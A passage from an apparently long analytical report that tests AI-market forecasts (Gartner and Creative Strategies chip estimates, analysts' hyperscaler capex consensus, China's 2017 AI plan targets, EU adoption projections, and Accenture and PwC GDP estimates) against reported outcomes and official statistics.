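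| Gartner's forecast | Year | All AI chips, $bn | Nvidia's data-centre revenue, $bn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 2024 | 67.1 | 115.2 | 1.7 |
| May 2024 | 2024 | 71.3 | 115.2 | 1.6 |
| May 2024 | 2025 | 92.0 | 193.7 | 2.1 |

Gartner's forecasts covered every maker's AI chips, including those in PCs, consumer devices and cars, yet Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone far exceeded them. The ratios don't measure Gartner's error exactly, because Nvidia's figure also includes complete systems and networking equipment. But even if no other company had sold any AI chips, Gartner's 2025 forecast could have been right only if chips made up less than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Gartner also expected more than half of the 2024 market to lie outside computers. The 2025 forecast was almost certainly too low, though by an uncertain amount.

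In its May 2024 release, Gartner also valued the AI accelerators in servers at $21 billion for 2024. Nvidia's growth rate implies that its data-centre revenue had already reached about $48 billion in the year to January 2024. Either Gartner counted only a small part of what buyers pay for these products, or its starting figure was wrong.

The growth forecast is easier to judge because differences in definition matter less. Gartner expected server accelerators to reach $33 billion by 2028, growing 12% a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 68% in fiscal 2026. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier.

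*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a July 2026 retrospective from the analyst firm Creative Strategies, describes a June 2023 model that valued the market for AI computing chips at roughly $43 billion in 2023 and $125 billion in 2027. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the first quarter of its fiscal 2027 was $75.2 billion, or 60% of the model's figure for the whole market in 2027. Bajarin notes that the two figures are not directly comparable because Nvidia's revenue includes systems and networking.

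2027 has not begun, so the model's forecast cannot be checked yet, but sales would have to fall extraordinarily for it to be right. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue stays at its October level, it will total about $430 billion a year. The forecast could then be right only if chips made up less than 29% of that revenue and no other company sold any.

Forecasters do much better over a few months. S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026) reports that Wall Street analysts expected Nvidia's total revenue to be $66.2 billion in the quarter to January 2026. Actual revenue was $68.1 billion, 2.9% higher. These analysts had Nvidia's guidance and its customers' announced spending plans, which nobody had for 2025 when Gartner made its forecast in May 2024.

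### Total chip sales

Forecasts for the whole chip industry were much closer. Bajarin cites a January 2024 model that put total sales at $645 billion in 2024 and $718 billion in 2025. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body that compiles chip makers' sales, reported $630.5 billion and $795.6 billion. Bajarin calls the model 2.3% high for 2024 and 10.8% low for 2025. The first percentage is relative to the outcome and the second relative to the forecast, but dividing the outcome by the forecast in both years gives similar errors, with ratios of 0.98 and 1.11. In December 2023 Gartner (2023) forecast $624 billion for 2024, within about 1% of the reported total.

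As with IDC's 2016 forecast, the totals were accurate but the parts had large errors. Bajarin reports that a late-2023 forecast put 2024 memory chip sales at roughly $130 billion and that actual sales were $165 billion, an error ratio of 1.27. Total chip sales that year were close to the forecasts, so other kinds of chip probably sold less than expected.

### How much the retrospective proves

Bajarin separates outcomes from comparisons with newer forecasts, and many of the retrospective's most striking numbers are only revisions:

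- A June 2023 forecast put revenue from network switches for AI at $8.5 billion in 2027. Eleven months later the figure was $15.2 billion, 79% higher.
- A May 2024 model put worldwide capital expenditure on data centres at $500 billion in 2027. Creative Strategies now expects $1.18 trillion from seven companies.
- An August 2023 forecast gave industry capacity for CoWoS, a way of packaging processors and memory together, as 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025. A model from January 2025 expected the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC alone to exceed 80,000 by the end of that year.

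Judging by company accounts, the data-centre forecast already looks too low. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although some of Amazon's share went on things other than data centres. The packaging forecast was also wrong in one respect, because it gave little chance of packaging remaining a bottleneck after 2024. In July 2026 TSMC still described packaging as tight enough to limit customers' growth.

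Other comparisons are weaker. Bajarin compares the chip company Broadcom's AI revenue for one quarter of fiscal 2026 with an old forecast for all of fiscal 2025. This shows how fast Broadcom grew, but not whether the forecast was wrong. Bajarin acknowledges that the retrospective also compares the power drawn by the newest server racks with a forecast for the average rack.

Creative Strategies sells research and forecasts, and the article ends with the question of whether even its current forecasts are too low. It does not name most of the old forecasters, so readers cannot tell whether it chose typical forecasts or the worst misses. It also gives two different figures from its own model for accelerators in 2027, $720 billion and $770 billion. The outcomes it takes from company accounts and trade statistics deserve more weight than its estimates of how much further the market will grow.

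### Goldman Sachs's estimate for 2025

In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI investment could approach $200 billion worldwide by 2025, including $100 billion in the United States. They based the estimate on the bank's revenue projections for companies exposed to AI and on the growing number of companies that mentioned AI on earnings calls. Their earlier research had found that such mentions tend to precede increases in capital spending. The estimate covered companies that develop models, supply infrastructure or write AI software, and the businesses that buy from them.

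According to Fox Business' *Global investment in AI could near $200 billion by 2025*, the forecast was $110.2 billion for 2023 and $158.4 billion for 2025, both below the headline figure.

No company reports "AI investment", so measuring the outcome requires an assumption. Goldman Sachs' later estimate, *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), subtracts each hyperscaler's 2022 capital expenditure and counts the rest as AI investment, because the bank's equity analysts think nearly all the increase since 2022 went to AI projects. Vanguard's chart gives $159 billion for 2022 and $416 billion for 2025, an increase of $257 billion. This is 1.3 times the $200 billion headline figure and 1.6 times the $158.4 billion forecast.

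Those ratios are probably too small, because the hyperscalers are only some of the investors that the 2023 estimate covered. As a rough check, Goldman's 2026 article puts worldwide AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, including about $1 trillion in 2026. That leaves about $800 billion for 2023 to 2025, roughly twice what the 2023 forecast implied for those years. The $1.8 trillion figure is an average of several methods whose results differ for the earlier years, so the error ratio can't be estimated more precisely than 1.5 to 2.

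The economists forecast the scale of AI investment more accurately than its timing. In 2023 they wrote that it could eventually peak at 2.5% to 4% of US GDP, and they expected the investment cycle to begin affecting the economy in the second half of the decade. The 2026 article estimates AI investment at 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 and projects 2.5% for 2027, the bottom of the 2023 range.

### Analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure

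Wall Street analysts estimate each large company's capital expenditure, and data firms average the estimates into a consensus. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20% for the year. Actual growth exceeded 50% in both years.

The table below applies that 20% to the previous year's spending in Vanguard's series. For 2026, it uses the consensus Goldman reported in December 2025.

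| Year | Consensus shortly before or at the start of the year, $bn | Spending, $bn | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 185 | 241 | 1.30 |
| 2025 | about 290 | 416 | 1.44 |
| 2026 | 527 | 777 (estimate) | 1.47 |

The last row is provisional, and Goldman and Vanguard may not include exactly the same companies. But the October guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as compiled by Fitzgerald, totals $720 billion to $740 billion. That is at least 1.37 times the December consensus, even though it excludes Oracle and other large builders. To reach $720 billion, the four companies need to spend about $205 billion in the last quarter, slightly less than they spent in the third.

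These are large errors for forecasts of a single year. Analysts expected spending to recover in 2024 after a slight fall in 2023, but they greatly underestimated the recovery. They expected growth to slow in 2025 and 2026, but it sped up. In December 2025 they expected the hyperscalers' year-on-year growth to fall from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026. The four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier.

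Earlier forecasts for 2026 were further off. The investment site I/O Fund gives the first consensus as $284 billion. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, written for the investment firm Coatue in late 2025, put the consensus at about $518 billion, 65% higher than at the start of that year, which implies a starting figure of about $314 billion. By then analysts were raising their estimates after almost every round of company results. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* gives $667 billion after the fourth-quarter 2025 results, and Goldman gives $794 billion in August 2026. Vanguard's estimate of $777 billion is about 2.5 times the implied consensus of January 2025.

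In August 2025 analysts still expected little growth in 2026. Figures from the investment bank Roth, published by Morningstar, show an expected increase of $115 billion for the four companies in 2025 but no more than about $50 billion in 2026, half of it from Meta. But Google's guidance for 2026 rose by $20 billion between January and October alone.

The companies also underestimated their own spending, though by much less. The midpoint of their combined guidance rose 13%, from about $645 billion in January 2026 to $730 billion in October. The January figure includes Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft.

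Comparing spending with past investment booms was a cruder method than adding up analysts' estimates, but it came closer to the outcome for 2026. Goldman wrote in a December 2025 article that the hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the late-1990s telecoms investment boom, relative to the size of the economy. It concluded that the consensus might be as much as $200 billion too low, which would put spending at about $727 billion. That figure was an upper limit, not a forecast, and this is only one case.

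Analysts seem to have underestimated big technology companies' spending even before generative AI. Barron's' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) examined forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Over the past decade, analysts raised their first estimate for a given year by an average of 33%. For fiscal 2027 they have already raised it by 183%, including an increase from $82 billion to $301 billion for Alphabet. However, these five companies are among the decade's most successful, and analysts might well have overestimated spending by companies that shrank.

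The consensus for later years assumes another sharp slowdown in spending growth. Vanguard's chart shows spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Past errors are a reason to distrust that plateau, but they do not guarantee that spending will exceed it. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. It was negative in the latest quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. Like IDC's infrastructure forecasts, these forecasts have not yet been tested in a slump.

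### Use of AI by businesses

Forecasts of how quickly businesses would use AI, by contrast, were too high. Bajarin cites an early survey in which chief technology officers expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024. A 2024 survey of IT departments found that 52% of respondents had at least one AI application running, but only 10% had AI in production at scale. Later surveys of chief information officers found that the share in production was 30% in 2024 and 39% in 2025.

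The 10% and 30% figures for the same year differ because they come from different questions put to different respondents. Even the broadest measure, which counts any company with one application running anywhere, is only about half of what the technology officers had expected. Bajarin attributes the gap to forecasters treating a company with one AI application as if it had reorganised its work around AI.

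Bajarin also argues that forecasts of business spending on AI were too low, but the evidence is weaker than for infrastructure. A 2023 forecast put spending on generative AI software at about $150 billion within three years. Creative Strategies estimates $175 billion to $200 billion for 2026, about 25% more at the midpoint. The estimate also includes services and computing, and Bajarin accepts that the comparison is only directional. If services and computing make up more than a fifth of the total, spending on software alone is below the forecast.

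The result for infrastructure is much clearer. The two errors can coexist because cloud companies build data centres before their customers need them, and one department can use a great deal of AI while the rest of its company uses none. A policymaker would be wrong to infer from capital expenditure that most firms had already changed how they work, or from slow adoption that AI developers were short of computing power.

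### What the accounts leave out

Capital expenditure differs from investment in AI. Goldman's economists estimated in August 2026 that the usual consensus figure for the US hyperscalers' capital expenditure, $794 billion, was about $200 billion below worldwide AI investment in 2026 because it left out private companies and most foreign ones. It was also about $200 billion above AI investment in the United States because the hyperscalers build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI. According to Fitzgerald's figures, $27.6 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter went to parts of the company outside its cloud business.

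Financing arrangements can also move spending out of the figures. Meta has agreed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Most of that construction will not appear in Meta's capital expenditure. Finance leases can instead lead to double counting, since the same servers may count as capital expenditure for both their owner and the company leasing them from the owner.

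Nvidia has also backed loans to AI start-ups that buy its chips, and Estrada quotes the management scholar Kathryn Harrigan, who says this makes underlying demand harder to assess. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals* describes Nvidia as a major investor in the companies that develop AI models and build the infrastructure to run them. If a supplier lends customers the money to buy its products, its revenue depends partly on its willingness to lend.

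According to its accounts, Nvidia bought $17.5 billion of shares in private companies in fiscal 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before. Even if all that money had come back as chip orders, subtracting it would leave data-centre revenue of $176 billion, nearly twice Gartner's 2025 forecast for all AI chips. Share purchases therefore cannot explain the forecasting error, but this calculation leaves out loan guarantees and money that Nvidia's customers raised from one another.

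The accounts may also prove unreliable. Estrada reports, citing Reuters, that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The investigation's focus is unclear, and the agency has not found wrongdoing. If the investigation led Nvidia to restate past revenue, the outcomes used above would change, but the company would have to publish the correction.

Spending on capacity does not measure its value to users. Minton observed in December 2025 that most AI investment that year was in service providers' infrastructure. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that investors are still watching for returns on the spending. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor and former chief economist of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Barron's that the worry is overblown because the growing revenue of Anthropic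 and OpenAI proves that people will pay for AI services. That revenue is better evidence of demand than chip sales because it comes from users, but it does not measure how much they benefit. Google expects its servers to last six years, so the return on those it bought in 2026 will depend on what customers pay until about 2032.

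## National strategy targets against official statistics

A government can help to meet its own target, and its agencies often produce the statistics used to judge whether it did. Checking a national target therefore means comparing it with the outcome and finding out whether officials were still counting the same products as when they set it.

### China's targets and the announced result

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, gives these targets:

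| By | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | more than 150 billion yuan | more than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | more than 400 billion yuan | more than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | more than 1 trillion yuan | more than 10 trillion yuan |

Every target is a minimum. The passage that sets the targets does not list the products that belong to the core or to the related industries, and the plan has no estimate of the industry's size in 2017. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) gives an estimate for that year of 15.2 billion yuan, from the market-research firm iiMedia. From that base, the 2020 target required a tenfold rise in three years, or about 115% a year. The later targets required much slower growth, 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030.

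In March 2026 Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, announced that the core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and above the 2030 target. If the 2025 target, set in 2017, were scored as a forecast, its error ratio would be 3.0 over eight years, meaning the industry outgrew it by about 15% a year.

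Global Times' *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) reported the figure of 1.2 trillion yuan in December 2025 as a projection by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under Li's ministry. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) still described it as an expectation in January 2026. CAICT published an estimate for the completed year in August, with growth rates for each part of the industry, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026).

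### Who decides what belongs to the core industry

CAICT's January report attributes the 2024 total to the institute's own calculations, and the ministry that oversees CAICT is also responsible for developing the industry. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders have no agreed standard to check them against. In 2022, after the first target year had passed, Peng, Peng and Chen wrote in *人工智能统计与核算问题研究* that neither China nor any other country had a unified standard for measuring AI in economic statistics. They warned that the statistics had fallen behind the industry and could not properly support policy.

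Four years later, Zhu, Geng and He (2026), in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, were still proposing a monitoring system. Geng works at the research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics. The bureau does publish a figure for the wider digital economy. Its *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts value added in those industries at 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5% of GDP. CAICT instead adds up revenue, so its total, like Gartner's, can count a purchase more than once and should not be compared with GDP.

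Zhu and colleagues also trace how official definitions have changed. In 2018 a standards institute divided AI into core, associated and derivative businesses, similar to the 2017 plan's split between core and related industries. By 2021 the equivalent white paper divided the industry into foundation, technology and application layers, the last of which covers the use of AI in other industries. The ministry's 2024 guide had four layers: foundation, framework, model and application. These layers describe a supply chain and do not mark where the core industry ends.

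CAICT's own count includes an application layer, and it is the largest part. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives the breakdown for 2024:

- infrastructure, 309.9 billion yuan
- models and frameworks, 31.5 billion yuan
- applications, 566.5 billion yuan

AI-powered smartphones, computers and connected vehicles drove the growth in applications. A reader of the 2017 plan could reasonably have counted phones and cars among the related industries, which had a separate 2025 target of 5 trillion yuan. The label for the total has also changed. When CAICT released the 2024 total in September 2025, *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元* (Sun, 2025) reported it as the size of the "AI industry". In January 2026 CAICT used the same total and growth rate for the "core AI industry".

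The total also looks large beside international figures. Sun's article quotes IDC's estimate that the world spent $315.9 billion on AI in 2024. CAICT's total for China is about $124 billion, or 39% of that, though CAICT counts only 15% of the world's AI companies as Chinese. Exports and double counting could explain part of the gap, but the simpler explanation is that CAICT counts more activity as AI than IDC does.

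CAICT has since led the drafting of two standards, one for defining the AI sector and one for identifying AI companies. Published standards should make future totals easier to compare with one another, but they will not make the totals from 2019 to 2025 any easier to compare.

### How the count grew

Officials announced the earlier totals in speeches, and journalists reported them. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) and Wang's *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (2023) each quote a vice minister, while Gao, writing for the Chinese semiconductor news site ijiwei, quotes the ministry's planning director. Yan's *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (2024) gives the total for 2023. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes a regular statistical report on the country's internet, also has a figure for 2024, reported in People's Posts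 and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025).

| Announced | Year described | Size, bn yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 2019 | 51 | Xinhua |
| July 2022 | not given | more than 400 | Gao |
| July 2023 | not given | 500 | Wang |
| June 2024 | 2023 | 578 | Yan |
| July 2025 | 2024 | more than 700 | People’s Posts and Telecommunications News |
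| September 2025 | 2024 | more than 900 | Sun |
| March 2026 | 2025 | more than 1,200 | Xinhua |

In the first and largest jump, the total rose almost eightfold in the less than two years between announcements, while the number of AI companies that officials reported rose only from 2,600 to 3,000. Revenue per company would have had to grow from about 20 million yuan to more than 130 million. The industry was growing quickly, but Yan reports 13.9% growth for 2023. Officials almost certainly changed what they counted between 2020 and 2022, and the change alone brought the total up to the 2025 target three years early.

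A smaller change of the same kind followed in 2025. CAICT said its 2024 total was 24% higher than the year before, which implies about 730 billion yuan for 2023. Yan's figure for 2023 is 578 billion, and 24% growth from there would give 717 billion for 2024, close to the internet centre's figure. The Beijing government was apparently using the smaller total too. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City* (2025), published that June, puts the city's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan, or half of the national total. The September release therefore raised the whole series by roughly 27% and gave a growth rate calculated on the new basis.

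CAICT does not appear to have lowered its 2024 figure of 900 billion yuan, although 40% growth to exactly 1.2 trillion in 2025 would imply only about 857 billion for 2024. CAICT gave the 2025 total as more than 1.2 trillion. In August 2026 it reported growth of 22% in applications, 59% in infrastructure and 189% in models and frameworks. Applying these rates to the 2024 breakdown gives 1.27 trillion yuan, up 40%.

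### Whether China met the targets

Without the 2025 revision, the 1.27 trillion yuan figure falls to about 1.0 trillion, still 2.5 times the 2025 target. The earlier jump matters much more, and two rough calculations give an idea of what the industry might have been worth if officials had kept counting as they did in 2019.

One estimate of the industry's 2025 size on the 2019 count starts from that year's 51 billion yuan and assumes growth of 30% a year until 2022, followed by the official rates of 13.9%, 24% and 40%. It gives about 220 billion. A second estimate assumes that China's industry grew as fast as IDC's measure of worldwide AI spending, which rose almost tenfold between 2019 and 2025. It gives about 500 billion, or 360 billion after adjusting for IDC's wider definition in 2021. The target of 400 billion lies within this range, so China may or may not have met it on the 2019 count.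 Most of the threefold margin over the target comes from the change in what officials counted.

The evidence on whether China met its first target, 150 billion yuan for 2020, conflicts. The ministry's figure for 2019 was 51 billion, which would have had to triple in the first year of the pandemic to reach the target. This suggests that China missed it. Local figures suggest that China met it. A district document published by the Shanghai Municipal Government puts the 2020 output of AI and related industries in Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, at 45.3 billion yuan, about a fifth of the city's total. That implies about 227 billion for Shanghai alone, about 50% more than the target for the whole country. However, the district's figure includes related industries, which the national target for the core industry excluded.

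There seems to be no official assessment of whether the plan met its targets. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in its AI policy database last updated in April 2023, lists the plan as not evaluated. Neither Li nor CAICT gave a result for related industries when announcing the 2025 total, although the target for those industries was more than twelve times the core industry's.

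Applications made up 55% of CAICT's 2025 total, so infrastructure, models and frameworks came to at least 540 billion yuan. The industry therefore exceeded the 400 billion target even with all phones and cars excluded. Most of that 540 billion was infrastructure, which grew with the same worldwide investment boom that made IDC's forecasts inaccurate. Models and frameworks came to about 84 billion yuan, a fifth of the target. A policymaker who takes the total for the "core AI industry" as the size of the business of building AI models would overestimate that business by a factor of about 14.

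Growth may also look slower under a more transparent method. Zhu and colleagues tested theirs on "Region A", apparently Zhejiang province, since their appendix is a catalogue for that province. They count every company in industries such as chip manufacturing and robot making, then search other companies' descriptions for 110 keywords and ask government departments to confirm the matches. In 2024 the region's core AI revenue grew 11.6%, less than half CAICT's national rate, and profits fell 2.1%. One region cannot represent the country, though CAICT names Zhejiang among the five regions that together hold more than 80% of the national industry. The method is also broad, since its keywords include "blockchain", "database" and "virtual reality".

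### What the cities' totals add up to

The AI industry totals for Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 add up to more than the total for all of China. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's industry above 550 billion yuan in 2025, up more than 30%, which implies about 420 billion in 2024. Adding Beijing's 350 billion gives about 770 billion for the two cities, while the internet centre's national total was little more than 700 billion.

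Beijing and Shanghai would account for 85% of CAICT's larger total of 908 billion, leaving 15% for the rest of China, including Guangdong, where Huawei and Tencent are based. Shanghai's figure probably includes more than CAICT's does. The city's 2025 target covered the whole AI industry, without the word "core", and its earlier totals appear to include related industries.

Beijing's figure for 2024 also changed. In December 2024, Beijing Municipal Government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024) projected a total of more than 300 billion yuan for the year, up over 12%. The city concluded that it would meet its three-year plan's goal a year early. Six months later, the reported total for 2024 was nearly 350 billion. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) sets a goal of more than 550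 billion yuan for 2026, which would require growth of about 25% a year from 2024.

### Why a target is not a forecast

Shanghai is the clearest example of a government choosing a target it was likely to beat. In its plan for 2021 to 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization aimed for an industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025, the same amount that the State Council had set for all of China. This required growth of 12% a year. In Xuhui, which produced about a fifth of the city's output, the industry had grown by at least 30% a year for three years running. A forecaster who knew this would be unlikely to have predicted only 12% for the city, but it was a sensible target because it committed the city to little and could let it announce success later. The 2025 outcome was at least 1.38 times the target.

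Governments can also spend money to meet their own targets. Shanghai gives start-ups coupons for computing power, models and training data, worth up to 1 million yuan for each type. The city hosts a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan and has its own fund of 22.5 billion. Even if both funds had spent all their money in 2025 and every yuan had become revenue for an AI company, they would account for only 15% of the city's total. Most of the growth must have come from elsewhere, but nobody can observe how much would have happened without the policies.

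These advantages distort the result in different ways. A low target makes success easy without changing the industry, a subsidy makes the industry larger, and a change in the definition raises only its measured size. An error ratio does not separate these effects, and it treats a target as a forecast. China's plan set targets of "more than" each amount, so an industry three times as large would meet the plan, but the same result would be a serious error in a forecast.

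The "AI Plus" action plan, issued by China's State Council in August 2025, calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Arcesati describes such numbers as aspirations and cites observers who regard them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Arcesati also asks how the plan's success would be judged, and suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better measure than the number of robots installed.

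The ministry already publishes one adoption figure, the share of larger manufacturers that have adopted AI. Li said in March 2026 that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had done so by the end of 2025. This figure cannot be used to track the AI Plus target, which concerns devices, agents and applications.

### The European Union's adoption goal

The European Union has a similar target that is much easier to check. Its Digital Decade programme aims for at least 75% of companies to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030. National statistical offices survey companies under common rules, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, compiles the results. Eurostat is part of the European Commission, so the EU also measures its own progress, but unlike CAICT, Eurostat publishes its survey questions and definitions.

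Eurostat's figures for the share of companies with at least ten employees that use AI are:

| Year | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6% |
| 2023 | 8.0% |
| 2024 | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 20.0% |

The target combines three technologies, and a company counts if it uses any one of them. Companies could therefore reach 75% largely by moving their email and files to the cloud, so meeting the target would be weak evidence of AI use.

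The Commission also publishes projections, which are closer to forecasts than its targets are. In its 2024 report on the state of the Digital Decade, it projected that on current trends 64% of companies would use cloud services in 2030, 50% would use data analytics and 17% would use AI. AI adoption passed the projected level within about a year, reaching 20% in 2025, so the error ratio is already 1.18 with five years still to run. A straight-line rise from 8% in 2023 to 17% in 2030 would have put adoption at under 11% in 2025, just over half the actual share.

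The projection failed because it relied on a recent trend that did not continue. When the Commission published it in July 2024, the latest survey was from 2023, and the share of companies using AI had risen by less than half a percentage point in two years. Those surveys largely predate the spread of generative AI in offices. By contrast, the technology officers who expected almost universal use by the end of 2024 overestimated it because they assumed that enthusiasm for the new tools would turn into use almost at once.

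The survey also counts a company as a user whether it runs its factory with AI or has a few employees who draft text with a chatbot, and cheap general-purpose assistants have made the second kind of use far easier to start. The EU's definition has stayed much more stable than China's, but a rising EU total can still reflect shallower use as well as wider use. For planning around AI's effects on work, the 20% figure is best read as the share of companies that have started using AI.

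## Forecasts of AI's contribution to GDP against national accounts

Statistical offices can count the companies that use AI but cannot measure what AI adds to GDP, so the large estimates can only be tested against overall growth. In 2025 the world economy was smaller than PwC had expected it to be even if AI added nothing, so growth so far does not support the estimates. This is only weak evidence against them, because the pandemic reduced output and some of the gains PwC modelled would barely show up in GDP.

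### The assumptions behind the totals

The consulting firm Accenture estimated in 2016 that AI could double annual growth in 12 developed economies by 2035. Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* adapted a model by the economist Robin Hanson to treat work as a set of tasks that either a person or a machine could do. It used research by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne to estimate the share of tasks that machines could take over, assumed that economies would achieve half of that potential, and then adjusted the result for each country's readiness to use new technology. It also assumed constant employment, so every job lost to a machine would be offset by someone finding work elsewhere.

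Purdy and Daugherty's forecast depends mostly on how their model classifies AI. Economists usually assume that a new technology raises total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. On that assumption, they estimated that AI would add $897 billion to US output in 2035. When they also treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, the estimate rose by $7.4 trillion.

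| Country | Output in 2035 without AI, $bn | Gain through total factor productivity, $bn | Further gain from AI as a factor of production, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23,835 | 897 | 7,408 |
| Japan | 6,059 | 162 | 1,906 |
| Germany | 3,735 | 87 | 992 |
| United Kingdom | 3,206 | 78 | 735 |

In each of these countries, about nine-tenths of the forecast gain depends on treating AI as a new factor of production. The conventional gain of 2% to 4% may be too low, because national accounts already count robots and software as capital, and AI could raise output by adding to that stock.

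The claim that growth would double also applies to a single year. Accenture expected the US economy to grow by 4.6% in 2035, compared with 2.6% without AI. It put total output 35% above the baseline, which implies that AI would add an average of about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth from 2016. For Britain, it expected the growth rate to rise from 2.5% to 3.9%, well short of double.

PwC's estimate that AI will contribute up to $15.7 trillion in 2030, or 14% of world GDP, uses a different method. Its technical report, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), attributes $6.6 trillion to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to better products.

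No data existed on companies' past use of AI, so PwC estimated the productivity gain from a broader category of capital that included AI-related technology. It assumed that AI would affect output per worker in the same way as the rest of the category. It used one country to represent each region, such as Argentina for Latin America, and assumed that every job with at least a 70% chance of automation by 2030 would be automated. This method gave a direct gain of 57% in North American labour productivity, which the general equilibrium model converted into a 6.7% gain in GDP.

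Most of the estimate depends on what consumers would pay for better products. To put a money value on the personalisation scores in PwC's AI Impact Index, the economists used a Deloitte survey, which implied that consumers would pay an average of 25% more for a personalised product. In the model, higher demand raises profits, which attracts new firms, and their competition lowers prices. For product quality, the economists had no suitable research, so they asked colleagues for the smallest effect that could reasonably correspond to each score.

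PwC's own checks suggest that much of its forecast depends on personalisation. When PwC cut the effect of quality by 35%, the total fell by $0.5 trillion, which suggests that quality contributes about $1.4 trillion. PwC describes the value of consumers' saved time as negligible, so personalisation must provide most of the remaining $7.7 trillion, which is about half of the headline figure. PwC did not publish a test with a lower value for personalisation. Its other two checks changed how fast firms adopt AI. The gain in 2030 would be $11.2 trillion if adoption took ten years longer, and $14.2 trillion if it began later but rose more steeply. PwC did not test different estimates of AI's effect on productivity or of the number of automated jobs, which it considered more robust.

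McKinsey's 2018 estimate that AI would add $13 trillion to world output by 2030 assumed that about 70% of companies would use at least one type of AI by then. In the EU, 20% of companies did in 2025. Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate of a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years assumes that companies adopt generative AI widely. The ten years have no clear starting date, since nobody knows when that will happen.

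There were also low estimates at the time. A 2016 study by the consultancy Analysis Group, funded by Facebook and summarised in PwC's technical report, put AI's effect at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, an average of at most 0.4% of world GDP a year. Governments mostly quoted the higher estimates.

### How the conditions disappeared

The large figures were estimates of potential gains, and they came with conditions. For example, *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence*, by Accenture's modelling partner Frontier Economics, said the gains would come "if adoption of these technologies takes hold firmly".

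The firms dropped some of the caution in their own publications. Purdy and Daugherty wrote that AI had the potential to double growth, but Accenture's press release was headed *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016). PwC's main finding was that world GDP could be "up to" 14% higher, the highest of its four scenarios, but in a table in the same report it wrote that GDP "will be" 14% higher. Chainey (2017) made the same claim in *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*, an article for the World Economic Forum, where PwC launched the estimate.

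The British government first used Accenture's estimate, announcing a new digital strategy in 2017 with the claim that AI could add about £654 billion ($814 billion) to the economy by 2035. A government-commissioned review of the AI industry also cited Accenture later that year. Purdy and Daugherty had written that AI could add this amount "in 2035", meaning that output would be that much higher in that one year. "By 2035" could also mean the total over all the years until then. Only $78 billion of the $814 billion came from the conventional effect on productivity.

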